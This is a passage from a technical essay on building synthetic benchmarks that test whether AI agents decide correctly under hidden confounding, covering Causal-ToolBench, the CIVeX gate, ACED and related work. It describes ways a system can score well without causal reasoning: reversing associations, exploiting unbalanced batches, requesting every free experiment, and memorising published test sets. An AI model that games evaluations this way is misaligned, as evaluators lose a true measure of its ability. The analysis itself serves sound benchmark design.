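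In the adversarial regime, both coefficients have a magnitude of 2.5. Rovai says this strength is calibrated to flip the sign of the association and calls the result a "*definitional* adversary", meaning that the cases are difficult by construction, not because anyone found such confounding in real software logs. Rovai also proves that a rule that follows the sign of the association must take at least as many harmful actions as there are harmful cases with a flipped sign. This nearly restates the definition of a flipped sign, but it makes clear that the evaluator largely chooses the failure rate in this regime.

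The flip isn't universal, though. PolicyGate still decides correctly in 24% of the adversarial cases. It carries out 62% of the harmful actions but refuses 87% of the beneficial ones, which fits the estimate that beneficial effects are smaller and therefore easier for a bias of 3.3 to overturn. (A system could also do well here by reversing whatever the records suggest.)

A coefficient of 2.5 is hard to interpret, and it would mean something else in a benchmark with other units. Statisticians who study hidden confounding often use a unitless measure, the share of variation that the confounder explains. By this measure, a confounder at strength 0.6 explains about 8% of the variation in who got the action, and one at strength 2.5 explains 43%. Whether 43% is realistic depends on the field. A doctor who prescribes mainly based on a patient's frailty could well produce it, but it would be surprising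 if a single unrecorded variable had that much influence over routine database maintenance.

### Strong confounding leaves few comparable cases

Raising γ also makes untreated cases scarce among those with high values of the confounder. A case one standard deviation above average on the confounder gets the action with a probability of 92% at strength 2.5 and 98% at strength 4. *Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment for Estimating Causal Effects with Limited Overlap* (Zigler and Cefalu, 2017) describes this problem for observational studies in general, where strong confounding leaves treated cases with few similar untreated ones. If there are none, an analyst has to extrapolate from a model. The table's fourth column shows how quickly the comparable cases disappear.

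Overlap matters even when the confounder is hidden and cases can't be compared on it, because a good test also includes a control condition that uses the same equations but shows the system the confounder. If a system fails with the variable hidden and succeeds with it visible, the missing variable caused the failure. But if the visible version has poor overlap, a system that adjusts correctly could still fail for lack of comparable cases, and the control would be misleading.

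How much this costs depends on what the analyst assumes. Suppose the analyst sees U but assumes neither that the action has the same effect on everyone nor that U affects the outcome in a straight line. Compared with a randomised experiment of the same precision, the best available method then needs more records by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + e^{\gamma^2/2}}{2}$$

This factor is 1.3 at γ = 1, about 12 at γ = 2.5 and nearly 1,500 at γ = 4. If the analyst knows that the effect is the same for everyone, the factor falls to about 1.9 at γ = 2.5 and 2.7 at γ = 4, and also fitting a straight line lowers it to 1.8 and 2.1. In Causal-ToolBench the effect is constant within a case and the outcome equation is linear, so an ordinary regression works well on the visible version. The same regression could be badly wrong if effects varied or relationships were curved, because it would be extrapolating into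 regions with almost no data.

*How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) discusses even worse distributions, with so many cases near a 0% or 100% chance of treatment that no estimator can reliably achieve the usual rate of improvement, where quadrupling the data halves the error. The logistic equation with a bell-curve confounder doesn't reach that point, but at γ = 4 that difference is little practical help to an analyst who can't assume a constant effect.

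The evaluator can avoid most of the problem by setting the two coefficients separately. With γ = 1 and β = 4, the bias is 4 × 0.83 = 3.3, the same as at strength 2.5, but 97% of cases have between a 10% and a 90% chance of getting the action. The confounder now affects the outcome more, which makes the outcome noisier, so experiments have to be larger. Rovai's sweep raises γ and β together, so it can't show which of them a method is sensitive to.

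### Hand-written families and randomly drawn models

All six families in Causal-ToolBench have the same causal structure, with some confounders, an action and an outcome. The names and coefficients differ, but a method that works well on one family will probably work well on all six. A seventh family with this structure would make the benchmark larger but not much more varied.

The alternative is to draw whole models at random. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that does this. The evaluator first specifies a "Space of Interest", which sets the number of variables, how densely arrows connect them, the share of variables that are hidden, the allowed types of equation and noise, and the causal questions to ask. The program then draws a graph, hides some of the variables, gives each variable an equation and generates records. It picks an action and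 an outcome to ask about, and finds the true answer by simulating the intervention in the full model.

Panayiotou and colleagues compared their random SCMs with 11 hand-written ones from earlier work, using measured properties of each model. The hand-written SCMs occupied a very narrow region of the space that the random ones covered. The researchers also proved that the program can produce any dataset in the specified space, provided the variables have a limited number of values and the equations are flexible enough. This coverage guarantee means only that each of these datasets has a probability above zero, and that probability may be tiny. Linear models, for example, rarely turn up unless the evaluator asks for them.

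Variety matters because methods that do well in one kind of world may do badly in another. When Panayiotou and colleagues compared four methods for estimating average effects, one called DCM had the lowest average error in linear worlds, at 0.15 against 0.42 or more for the others. In worlds whose equations were small neural networks, DCM had the highest average error, at 0.028, and VACA had the lowest, at 0.009. But VACA returned no answer for 53% of the questions about linear worlds, and DCM's worst error there was 34 despite its low average. A benchmark with only one kind of equation would have produced a clear ranking without showing that the ranking depended on the equations.

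Random models can be poor tests of decisions, because nothing ensures that the association has the wrong sign or that the effect is large enough for the decision to matter. A sign flip depends on several coefficients, so the evaluator can't produce one with a single setting. Panayiotou and colleagues suggest that controlling such properties may require rejection sampling, in which the evaluator draws many models and keeps those that qualify. An evaluator could compute the true effect and the association for each draw, then keep equal numbers of models in which their signs match and in which they differ. This would keep the graphs varied while making the association misleading in half of the models.

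Random generation can also introduce accidental patterns. In the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), agents run experiments to work out a causal graph. The benchmark uses linear models with Gaussian noise and no hidden confounders. The paper acknowledges that the graphs are densest at the hardest levels and that this density leaks information. It also uses only eight random seeds per level, which the paper describes as enough to show broad trends but not to rank similar systems.

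Random models may also look nothing like the real world. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) try to reduce this gap by measuring the make-up of real datasets and drawing the components of their artificial ones from the same distributions. They then add an invented story from a real field. Because every model is new, they can generate a new test at any time, which makes it harder for an AI system to have memorised the answers. However, matching the make-up of real data doesn't make the causal relations realistic, because real data don't show what those relations are.

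To test decisions under confounding, I would start with a hand-written family of models, because the evaluator can change one coefficient and know why a case became harder. Random models are more useful afterwards, to check whether the result depended on the structure of that family.

### Difficulties other than confounding

In Causal-ToolBench, the agent faces one proposed action, which either helps or harms. Real decisions are often harder because the agent must also choose how much to do, or what to combine. The repair part of ACED covers several such problems. Chen and colleagues built 540 test worlds for it, 60 for each of nine causal structures. One of the nine is a sign flip like Rovai's, where the agent must move a control in the opposite direction from the one that looks best in the records.

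Dose is the simplest addition. Suppose that d units of a treatment change the outcome by 4d − d². One unit adds 3 points, two units add 4, four units add nothing and five units subtract 5. An agent that tests only five units will conclude that the treatment is harmful, and one that tests only one unit will miss part of the gain. In Chen and colleagues' "dose window" worlds, the best dose also lies between the smallest and largest allowed doses.

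Under their scoring, the dose also matters in other worlds, because a repair must recover at least 90% of the reference repair's improvement. In one greenhouse world, irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day when it should run at 25.6. The shortfall causes a hidden micronutrient problem, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Correcting it raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week. The world also includes three treatments that relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three controls that lower the yield above a certain dose. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because they both depend on a hidden difference between planting cohorts.

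When two actions interact, the effect of one depends on the other. If A and B are two on-off controls and the outcome changes by 0.2A + 0.2B + 3AB, each control alone adds only 0.2 points, but together they add 3.4. An agent that tests controls one at a time, which is normally good practice, will probably dismiss both. Chen and colleagues call this structure a "synergy pair".

Selection differs from confounding in that the bias comes from which records are kept. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether a team restarts a failing service, that half of the failures are severe, and that the restart does nothing. The log keeps a failure only if it was severe or the team restarted the service. All the logged failures without a restart are then severe, compared with half of those with a restart. If a severe failure lowers the outcome by 4 points, the restart appears to add 2 points. Because the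 restart was random, it shares no cause with the outcome, and most analysts would not think to adjust for common causes. The agent has to notice the filter or get unfiltered results by running its own experiment. *CausalGame*, a drone benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has one family of scenarios with hidden confounders and another built around selection.

Several causes can also act at once. If a production line loses 10 units of output to one fault and 10 to another, repairing either one recovers only half of the loss. An agent that stops at the first improvement therefore falls well short of the 90% mark. Chen and colleagues' "competing causes" worlds require both repairs.

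Evaluators should add these difficulties one at a time before combining them. In Chen and colleagues' hidden-subtype worlds, for instance, an agent that fails may have missed either the subgroup policy or the second cause, and a pass-or-fail result won't show which. Evaluators could also lengthen the causal chain, but the effect is less predictable. In Song and Cai's simulations, the observational model's disadvantage was 3.4 at depth one and 4.2 at depth eight, but it went up and down in between.

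### Checking the generator

A mistake in the generator can look like a mistake by the system under test. If a programming error reverses the sign of θ in the answer key, a system that reasons correctly will fail every case. The evaluator should therefore check the generator before testing any system.

The first check tests whether full adjustment recovers the planted effect. Rovai sampled 200 instances from each family and regressed the outcome on the action and the visible confounders. In the moderate regime, the regression recovered θ "within tolerance" in all six families. The paper doesn't give the tolerance, which must allow for the small bias from any hidden confounder. A stricter check also adjusts for the hidden confounders, which only the evaluator can observe. In both regimes, the estimate should then differ from θ only by sampling error.

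Next, the evaluator omits the hidden confounder and measures how far the estimate moves. Rovai notes that the adversarial estimates are biased by construction, but the size of the bias is worth checking too. The omitted-variable formula is an algebraic identity, so in any dataset the estimates with and without the confounder must differ by exactly the confounder's estimated coefficient times its adjusted gap. Both should be close to their planned values. A confounder with the wrong sign would still bias the estimate, but it would remove the trap by making a harmful action look even worse.

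In the randomised data, the hidden confounder acts only as noise, so a plain difference in averages should also recover θ. With β = 2.5, other noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 400 randomised rows, the standard error is about 0.27. That is precise enough for a typical effect of 2.8, but an effect of 0.3 would often appear to be absent or have the wrong sign. If the benchmark includes effects that small, a system that orders an experiment and reads it correctly may still decide wrongly, so the evaluator should supply more rows or drop those cases.

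Randomly drawn models need automatic checks because nobody can inspect thousands of graphs. Panayiotou and colleagues tested whether variables that should be independent according to the graph were independent in the data, and about 5% of these tests failed. About 5.5% of their tests of the rules that connect observations with interventions also failed. They attribute most of the failures to limited sample sizes. This is plausible, but they had already corrected for the number of tests, which should have removed many false alarms. Their checks on individual "what if" answers, which don't rely on sampling in the same way, all passed exactly.

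Finally, the reference answers need testing on fresh data. Chen and colleagues select the reference repair in each repair world from some 2,600 possible combinations of controls, not counting doses, so the one that looks best in a simulation may partly have been lucky. They therefore graded each reference repair again on newly simulated units, and it passed in all 540 worlds. They also confirmed that the misleading signals were correlated with the outcome without causing it, and that the controls meant to be inactive had no effect. In ACED-QUERY, running every reference answer through the final grader would have exposed the subgroup task that has no correct answer.

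## Removing cues that give the answer away

A generator can pass all of these checks and still produce a test that requires no causal reasoning. If every database index in the test were beneficial and every service restart harmful, a system could get full marks by reading only the action's name.

The final score often doesn't show how a system got its answers. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, had agents look for the direct causes of an outcome by buying observations and experiments. The two weakest of six models ran experiments that settled only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, yet they named exactly the right set in 13% and 33% of their attempts. (They may have settled a few more by regression on the observational data, which this count ignores.)

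### Names of actions

In Causal-ToolBench, all cases in a family share one action name, and Rovai made the action harmful in about half of them. This is called counterbalancing. The shares of harmful cases came out as follows:

| Family | Moderate regime | Adversarial regime |
|---|---|---|
| Database indexes | 46% | 53% |
| Service restarts | 52% | 44% |
| Migrations | 51% | 44% |
| Caches | 54% | 44% |
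| Log retention | 50% | 45% |
| Git branches | 49% | 44% |

These shares limit what a system can gain from the name alone. Its best strategy is to act in every family where most cases are beneficial and refuse in the others, which would be right in 52% of the moderate cases and 55% of the adversarial ones. Rovai's name-only baseline scored 51.7% and 44.5%, about the same as refusing everything (50.3% and 45.5%).

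The balance is less exact within single batches, each of which has only 20 or 25 cases from one family and random seed. The paper's main text gives the harmful share as between 40% and 60% in every batch, but according to an appendix, it occasionally falls outside that range. This is unsurprising, because if a coin toss decided whether each case was harmful, about a quarter of the batches would fall outside. This hardly affects the averages, but a system that gets feedback after each case could exploit an unbalanced batch. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of harmful cases instead of drawing it at random.

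### Names of variables

Variable names can also reveal the answer, because a language model has already learned in training that smoking causes cancer and that rain makes streets wet. Benchmark designers have dealt with this in three ways.

Liu and colleagues use random strings as column names, so general knowledge doesn't help. But the task then no longer resembles an analyst's work, since analysts normally know what the columns mean.

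In ACED's repair worlds, Chen and colleagues give the controls realistic names from a pool for each domain. In each world, they randomly assign these names to controls that fix the fault, only relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. Irrigation frequency may therefore fix the fault in one greenhouse and have no effect in another.

For CausalDS, Leban and colleagues have a language model invent names and a story to fit each causal graph, then use automated audits to check both against the graph. In one story, a subsidy and the permeability of the soil determine whether farmers irrigate, and irrigation and permeability both affect erosion. The story describes even the arrows that common sense might suggest, so the difficulty is working out whether irrigation's effect on erosion can be computed when nobody has measured permeability. Some of the names come from a database of real causal relations,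 so they also swapped the stories and names while leaving everything else unchanged, and they report that the results were stable.

Language models that write such stories can reintroduce the cue. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of planted facts to write up as realistic documents, and found that the models tended to replace unusual facts with stereotypical ones. With data from a model of intensive-care monitoring, Llama-3.1-70B got all the facts right at the first attempt for 82% of the typical combinations and 18% of the atypical ones.

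An evaluator who discarded the faulty texts would therefore mostly discard unusual cases. Suppose that half of the planned cases agree with common sense and half contradict it, and that those contradicting it fail as often as the atypical cases did here. After one attempt per case, 82% of the surviving cases would agree with common sense, and a system could do well by relying on it. Cheng and colleagues instead return each faulty text to the model with a list of its errors. After up to ten attempts, the success rates were 99% for typical cases and 88% for atypical ones, which would reduce the share of common-sense cases to 53%.

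### Checking whether names leak

Chen and colleagues tested whether names and scenarios give away the answers in ACED-QUERY, the part with ready-framed questions. They took 360 questions about causal structure from 60 worlds, replaced the variable names with labels such as X1 and X2, replaced the scenario with a generic description, and had models answer without any data. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed 45.3% correctly with the original names and scenarios and 44.4% with the replacements. Claude Haiku 5.5 guessed 45.0% and 43.6%. The 95% interval for the difference in Opus's accuracy has an upper limit of 5.6 percentage points, so any leak in these questions is small.

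But the audit covers only questions about structure, while most of ACED-QUERY's main score comes from decision tasks. Models that guessed without data correctly answered between 38% and 58% of a larger set of the main tasks. Some of that success doesn't depend on names. For example, seven of the ten list questions in the main set have an empty list as the correct answer, so a cautious guesser does well on them. To find out how much the names contribute, Chen and colleagues would have to anonymise the decision tasks too.

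The audit doesn't cover the repair worlds either. Their random assignment of roles should rule out a leak, but running a few agents without data would be an easy way to confirm this.

### The cost of misleading names

Shuffling the roles makes sensible prior knowledge useless and sometimes harmful. An agronomist in an ACED greenhouse would start with the controls that usually matter for yield. With only 15 experiments, each test of a plausible but irrelevant control leaves one fewer for finding the right one. A system that chose controls at random would do just as well as the agronomist, although the agronomist would do much better in a real greenhouse.

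Counterbalancing has a similar cost. Suppose that 80% of proposed indexes help in real databases, and that the evidence in one case is twice as likely if the index harms as if it helps. An experienced engineer would put the chance that it helps at

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = 67\%$$

and add the index. In a benchmark where half of the indexes are harmful, the same evidence leaves a chance of only 33%, and the engineer's reasonable judgement loses points. Telling every system how common harmful cases are would remove this disadvantage.

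Choosing names that contradict common sense in most cases would be worse than shuffling them, because a system could succeed by doing the opposite of what seems plausible. Chen and colleagues suggest building worlds in which domain knowledge narrows the search without giving the answer. For example, the names could indicate which five controls might be responsible for a fault, while the evaluator randomly picks the responsible control and the direction it should move. Running the same worlds with random strings as names would show how much each system gains from its domain knowledge.

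### Doing the opposite of what the records suggest

Perfectly balanced names don't help if the records are misleading in a predictable way. In Rovai's adversarial regime, PolicyGate follows the association in the records and is right in 24% of cases. A rule that always did the opposite would be right in 76%.

The published table also shows which errors the reversed rule would make. As shares of all cases, beneficial actions account for 54.5%, and PolicyGate carries out 6.9%, so the reversed rule would carry out the other 47.6%. Harmful actions account for 45.5%, and PolicyGate carries out 28.3%, so the reversed rule would refuse those and carry out the other 17.2%. Its accuracy would be 47.6 + 28.3 = 75.9%, with false executions in about 17% of cases.

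Rovai didn't test this rule, but it would be slightly more accurate than any of the three language-model set-ups in the same table, which range from 65% to 75%. Under the paper's scoring, it would score about 1.2 per case, compared with 0.99 for refusing everything. The language models would still score higher, at 1.57 to 1.82, because they make fewer false executions. With a hidden confounder of strength 3.5 or more, PolicyGate is almost always wrong, and the reversed rule would be almost perfect.

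A system could follow this rule without understanding anything about the particular case. It might have learned the rule from feedback on earlier cases or, if it is a language model, from the many textbook examples of Simpson's paradox in which the obvious answer is wrong.

### Fifty worlds with the same trap

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) illustrates both the problem and some ways to check for it. Xun trained small language models from scratch on generated records and tested them on 50 worlds. In every world, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X raised Y. A model saw a few records from a world and predicted Y for five values of X. Xun counted the model's answer as correct if the predictions clearly rose with X.

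The model trained and tested with observational records got 7 of the 50 worlds right and reversed the true direction in 29. With a mixture of observational and experimental records, 18 were right and 19 reversed, and with experimental records alone, 41 were right and 4 reversed. Xun concludes that models can learn the direction of an effect from experiments, but observational records in the prompt suppress this ability.

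However, a model that always predicted a rise would get all 50 worlds right, and so would a model that reversed every correlation it saw. The 41 correct answers alone therefore don't show that the tested model was using the experiments.

The first of Xun's several controls tested whether noise could explain the reversals. Even a perfect reader of four experimental records would get the sign wrong in 26% of worlds by chance, and averaging over eight sets of records lowers this to 9%. The 4 reversals in 50 are what noise alone would produce, but 19 and 29 are far too many for noise to explain.

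Xun also altered the observational records shown to the model trained on mixed evidence. The model got 16 of 33 worlds right with the true records, 20 with scrambled records, 21 with records from another world, and 25 with zeros in place of the records. So its answers depended on what the records contained. A model that always predicted a rise would have given the same answers in all four versions.

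The most informative control used worlds with effects in both directions. Xun converted 50 confounded worlds, 23 with positive effects and 27 with negative ones, from CLadder, a set of causal questions based on artificial graphs. The model trained on experimental records got the direction wrong in 24 of the 27 negative worlds. The model trained on mixed records got it wrong in 25, though in only 13 after a second training run. The effects in training had always been positive, and the models had partly learned to answer "positive".

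Xun then retrained both models with the sign of the effect drawn at random for each world. On worlds like those in training, the model with experimental records predicted 74% of the true slope on average, up from 18%, so it could infer the effect's direction when the sign was random. But on CLadder, whose worlds were unlike those in training, it still leaned towards positive answers almost as much as before.

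This retraining didn't remove the other shortcut, reversing the sign of the correlation. Xun reversed the effect and the confounding together, so the correlation for the confounded pairs still always had the wrong sign. The model with mixed records apparently didn't learn to exploit this, since its predictions were nearly flat. Training did little to encourage it, because most of the questions concerned other pairs of variables, whose correlations had the right sign. Xun checked on CLadder that the predictions of the model with experimental records tracked the true effects more closely than reversing the correlations could explain.

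### Mixing cases that look alike

The remedy is to include cases in which the records have the right sign and to make them look like the rest. Pooling Rovai's two regimes would already help, since PolicyGate would then be right in 66% of the 1,890 cases and the reversed rule in only 34%.

The numbers of flipped and unflipped cases should be equal among the confounded cases, not just in the test as a whole. Suppose a test has 100 cases, of which 50 are flipped, 25 are confounded without a flip and 25 are unconfounded. Always following the records and always reversing them each give the right answer in 50 cases. But a system may be able to recognise the unconfounded cases, perhaps because a note mentions that a coin toss decided who got the action. If it follows the records there and reverses them everywhere else, it will be right in 75 cases. With 40 flipped, 40 confounded but unflipped and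 20 unconfounded cases, the same strategy gives the right answer in 60, which is no better than always following the records.

The size of the association can also give a case away. At strength 2.5 the bias is about 3.3 and a typical effect about 2.8. If the two have opposite signs, the association is only about 0.5 in size, and if they have the same sign, it is about 6.1. A system could reverse the weak associations and follow the strong ones. To prevent this, the evaluator can choose the association first and then divide it between effect and bias in different ways:

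| Case | True effect | Bias | Association in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| Confounded, not flipped | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Confounded, not flipped | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Unconfounded | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The test also needs the mirror image of each row, with every sign reversed, so that acting every time doesn't win either.

The outcome noise should also match across cases. If the hidden variable always has a coefficient of 4 in the outcome equation, the evaluator can create all four biases by changing only how strongly that variable influences the action. Within the treated and untreated groups, the hidden variable adds about 12 units of variance to the outcomes in the flipped cases and 16 in the unconfounded cases. The evaluator can make up the difference by adding four units of ordinary noise variance to the flipped cases.

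As a final check, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict whether the action is beneficial, using only features that shouldn't matter, such as names, number of rows, size of the association and amount of noise. If the classifier beats chance on new cases, some cue remains.

Cases that match in all these respects must still differ in something a good causal reasoner can use, such as an account of how people chose the actions or the result of an experiment. Otherwise no system could do better than guess or refuse.

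### Traces of the simulation

Simulated data can contain patterns that reveal the causal order. Suppose X₁ is pure noise with a variance of 1, and X₂ and X₃ each equal the previous variable plus new noise with the same variance as X₁. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the columns by variance puts causes before effects. Alexander Reisach and co-authors pointed out this problem in 2021. In the drug example, such a pattern could show whether robustness came before or after the treatment, which was not supposed to be clear from the records alone. Rescaling every column to the same variance removes this particular pattern.

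The shape of the noise can also reveal which variable is the cause. If Y equals X plus noise, and both X and the noise are uniformly distributed, then Y varies by the same amount at every value of X, but X varies less at extreme values of Y. Statistical methods can use this asymmetry to identify the cause. Liu and colleagues' simulator uses uniform noise but gives every row slightly different coefficients, so the theorem behind these methods no longer applies. Some clues may remain, because varying coefficients make Y vary more when X is far from zero, which is also an asymmetry between cause and effect.

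Other artefacts distort scores without revealing answers. An early version of Liu and colleagues' simulator could draw the same row several times, which made large samples look more precise than they were. When they repeated 480 runs with a corrected version, the share of fully correct answers differed by only 0.6 percentage points. ACED-QUERY's data summaries left out a real category in 66 of the 70 main worlds because a common data-analysis library treats the value "None" as missing. Chen and colleagues disclose this but don't measure its effect on the scores.

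### Hints in the prompt

A prompt that mentions confounding tests whether a system can deal with the problem once it has been pointed out. In the more elaborate of Rovai's language-model set-ups, the prompt tells the model to ask for an experiment if the observational data can't identify the effect, and one of the prompt's two worked examples has a hidden confounder. The model also gets a causal graph with hidden confounding marked. A good score shows that the model can apply a rule about confounding, but it might not have thought of the problem without these cues.

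Liu and colleagues measured how much such a hint changes agents' behavior. In the version of their task with curved effects, agents had to isolate a variable's direct effect by holding the other variables fixed. They did so in 54% of experiments with the basic prompt, 59% with a prompt that only explained the goal and the scoring, and 97% with one that spelled out the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median number of controlled experiments per attempt rose from zero to nine.

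A test of how a system behaves in ordinary use should therefore give it a neutral request, such as asking whether to add the index. A second run with the hint is also useful, because a system that fails only without the hint has the skill but didn't recognise the need for it.

### Answers the system has seen before

Language models may also have memorised the data. Rovai supplements the artificial cases with two well-known datasets, the semi-synthetic records on premature babies and Robert LaLonde's job-training data. The trial behind LaLonde's data put the programme's benefit at $1,794, a figure that appears in many papers a model could have trained on. Rovai ran only statistical methods on these datasets, so memorisation did not affect the results, but it could affect a language model's results on the same data. With semi-synthetic data, an evaluator can simulate new versions of the outcomes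 and make the treatment harmful in half of them.

Artificial worlds avoid the problem only until somebody publishes them. Leban and colleagues released the tasks and grading data for one of their two exams, so future models could be trained on them. They also released the generator, so anyone can draw a new exam with the same composition and compare a model's scores on the two. A model that did much better on the published exam would probably have memorised some of it. Chen and colleagues released ACED's worlds and simulators but not the scripts that generate the worlds. Other researchers could shuffle the names in the existing worlds, but the equations and correct doses would stay the same.

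## Choosing what the system knows and which actions it may take

The patient files in the drug example are consistent with the drug either helping or doing harm. If an evaluator showed a system only these files and required a yes or no, the score would therefore depend on luck. The evaluator also has to give the system causal knowledge, let it experiment, or allow it to decline to answer.

### A procedure with four verdicts

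CIVeX, the decision procedure that Rovai's paper is named after, uses all three. An agent proposes an action, and CIVeX checks it before it runs. The proposal specifies the variable to change, its new value, the outcome to improve, the cost, and whether the agent could undo the action. CIVeX also gets the past records and a committed graph, a causal graph it treats as true. If a hidden variable may influence both the action and the outcome, the graph has a two-headed arrow between them.

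The check has four steps:

1. Requests that change nothing, such as reading data, go ahead. CIVeX rejects malformed or forbidden requests.
2. CIVeX looks for a way to compute the action's effect from the records, given the graph.
3. If it finds one, it estimates the effect and a lower confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true effect at most 5% of the time. The verdict is "execute" if the bound is at least zero and the cost is within a limit, and "reject" otherwise.
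4. If it finds none, the verdict is "experiment" if the action is reversible and cheap enough, and "abstain" otherwise.

For the second step, CIVeX can either adjust for recorded confounders, as in the drug example, or use front-door adjustment. Front-door adjustment works even with a hidden confounder, provided that the action's whole effect passes through a measured variable that the confounder doesn't directly affect. Suppose a drug raises a blood marker by 2 points and, among patients with the same treatment, each extra point of the marker is associated with a health score 0.5 points lower. The drug's effect on health is then 2 × (−0.5) = −1, however strongly the hidden confounder influenced who got the drug.

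CIVeX issues a certificate with each "execute" verdict. The certificate lists the graph, the assumptions, the method, the estimate, the bound and a digital fingerprint of the data. An auditor can use it to replay the decision.

### The database index, with and without a hidden confounder

Rovai works through a proposal to add an index to a database table. The committed graph shows query volume and write volume as the only confounders and has no two-headed arrow, so adjusting for these two variables is enough to identify the effect. A regression on the records estimates that the index saves 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The bound is above zero and the cost of 0.05 is under the limit of 0.5, so the verdict is "execute".

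Now suppose the engineers' experience is a hidden confounder. The records and the regression can stay the same, but the graph gains a two-headed arrow between the index and the time saved. The +3.10 is now the effect plus an unknown bias, and the +2.85 accounts only for sampling error. If the hidden confounder is as strong as in the benchmark's adversarial regime, where the bias is about 3.3, the true effect could be −0.2.

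CIVeX therefore stops at the second step. An engineer can drop the index later, so the verdict changes from "execute" to "experiment"; for an irreversible operation, it would be "abstain". In the experiment, a coin toss decides which tables get the index. CIVeX then runs again on the new data, with the two-headed arrow deleted from the graph, and executes or rejects based on the new lower bound.

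Under these rules, CIVeX can reject an action that probably helps. With the precision of the first example, an estimate of +0.20 has a lower bound of −0.05, so CIVeX rejects the action. More data might show whether it helps, but CIVeX requests an experiment only when the effect is unidentifiable, not when the estimate is imprecise.

The check also doesn't account for how strong the hidden confounding is. When Rovai varied its strength from 0.5 to 4, CIVeX scored 2.24 per case throughout, because it never used the confounded records. At strength 0.5, PolicyGate scored 2.75 by simply following those records. If an expert could vouch that the hidden confounder's coefficients are at most 0.6, the bias would be at most about 0.33. The index's lower bound would still be 2.85 − 0.33 = 2.52, and nobody would need to run an experiment. Rovai's definition of a certificate permits this kind of argument,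 but the version tested doesn't use it.

### What the 5% guarantee covers

Rovai proves that, for any proposal, the probability that the action is harmful and CIVeX executes it is at most 5%. CIVeX executes an action only if the lower bound on its effect is at least zero, and a harmful action's true effect is below zero. CIVeX can therefore execute a harmful action only when the lower bound is above the true effect, which happens at most 5% of the time.

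The proof depends on four assumptions: treating one case does not affect another, the graph is correct, cases with and without the action exist at every level of the adjustment variables, and the estimate and its bound are statistically valid for the data.

The 5% is a share of all proposals, not of executed actions. Suppose an agent proposes 900 actions that are barely harmful and 100 that are clearly beneficial. CIVeX could execute 45 of the harmful ones and all 100 of the beneficial ones, so 31% of the executed actions would do harm without violating the bound. An appendix to the paper describes the bound as a limit on the share of executed actions, which the proof doesn't establish. The guarantee also applies to each attempt separately. An agent that could resubmit a barely harmful action with fresh data would have about an even chance of getting it through within 14 attempts.

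CIVeX executed no harmful action in the benchmark's 1,890 cases. This is a weak test of the bound, because the typical harmful action in the benchmark has an effect of around −3. With a standard error like the one in the index example (about 0.15), the estimate would have to be wrong by more than 20 standard errors for CIVeX to execute such an action. Harmful actions with effects just below zero would be a much harder test.

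### Where CIVeX's advantage comes from

To isolate the contribution of the experiments, Rovai ran a version of CIVeX that abstains whenever the full version would request an experiment. The table gives the average scores. Its first row is the abstention floor, which is the score for refusing every action.

| Method | Moderate confounding | Adversarial confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every action | 1.43 | 0.99 |
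| CIVeX without experiments | 2.04 | 0.99 |
| CIVeX | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Oracle | 2.90 | 2.76 |

Under moderate confounding, the identifiability check and the lower bound add 0.61 to the floor without experiments, and experiments add another 0.25. Under adversarial confounding, CIVeX without experiments never executes anything, so it scores exactly the floor of 0.99. The entire gain from there to 2.23 comes from randomised data.

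If the verdict is "experiment" and a safe experiment is available for the case, the simulator gives CIVeX the matching randomised dataset. The experiment always succeeds, and the scoring deducts nothing for running it.

Even so, CIVeX fails to carry out 28% of the beneficial actions in the adversarial regime. The missed actions have an average effect of about 2.7, inferred from the scores, compared with 2.5 for beneficial actions overall. These effects are large enough to detect, so CIVeX probably missed the actions because no safe experiment was available.

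If experiments carry no penalty, a system doesn't have to judge when it needs one. In the adversarial regime, a rule that ignored the graph and requested every available experiment would make the same decisions as CIVeX. The score of 2.23 therefore doesn't show whether a system recognises confounding or simply always requests an experiment.

The system also doesn't have to decide whether an experiment is worth running. Suppose that an action is equally likely to have an effect of +2.8 or −2.8. Acting without knowing which and refusing to act both gain nothing on average. A system that knows the sign can act only when the effect is positive, which gains 1.4 on average, so an experiment that reveals the sign is worth running only if it loses less than 1.4. In Rovai's adversarial regime, deducting an average of 1.24 per case for experiments would cancel CIVeX's entire advantage over refusing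 every action.

Real experiments also do some of the harm they are meant to prevent. If an action slows each table by 3 milliseconds and engineers try it on half of 400 tables, 200 tables get slower before anyone knows the result. The engineers also have to decide how many tables to include and what to measure, and somebody may forget to follow the coin toss. The simulator handles all of these problems.

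### Experiments with a limit or a price

In ACED's repair worlds, Chen and colleagues give the agent 15 experiments, each run on 400 fresh units, and at most 32 turns. With about 25 controls, the agent can't test each one separately. It can change several at once, but then it may not know which of them produced the result.

They also varied the limit for Claude Opus 5.5. With a limit of 30 experiments, the share of worlds in which it both repaired the system and explained the fault correctly rose by 13 percentage points. With a limit of 8, the share of working repairs fell by 13 points. Each change amounts to seven of the 54 worlds, and the second could easily be chance (p = 0.07). Another model's results on the same worlds varied by about 20 points between identical runs, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much the limit matters.

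Liu and colleagues instead set prices. In Causal Discovery Bench, a single budget pays for rows of observational data and for rows of experimental data, which cost more. To set the budget, they estimate what a competent analyst would spend:

$$B_{\text{test}} = 10(p+1)\,c_o + \min(2k, p)\,\frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,c_e$$

Here p is the number of candidate causes, k is the number of true causes, and c_o and c_e are the prices of an observational and an experimental row. The first term is the cost of a quick screening of all the variables. The second is the cost of one experiment on each candidate that passes the screening, large enough for an 80% chance of detecting the smallest possible effect δ when the noise has variance σ².

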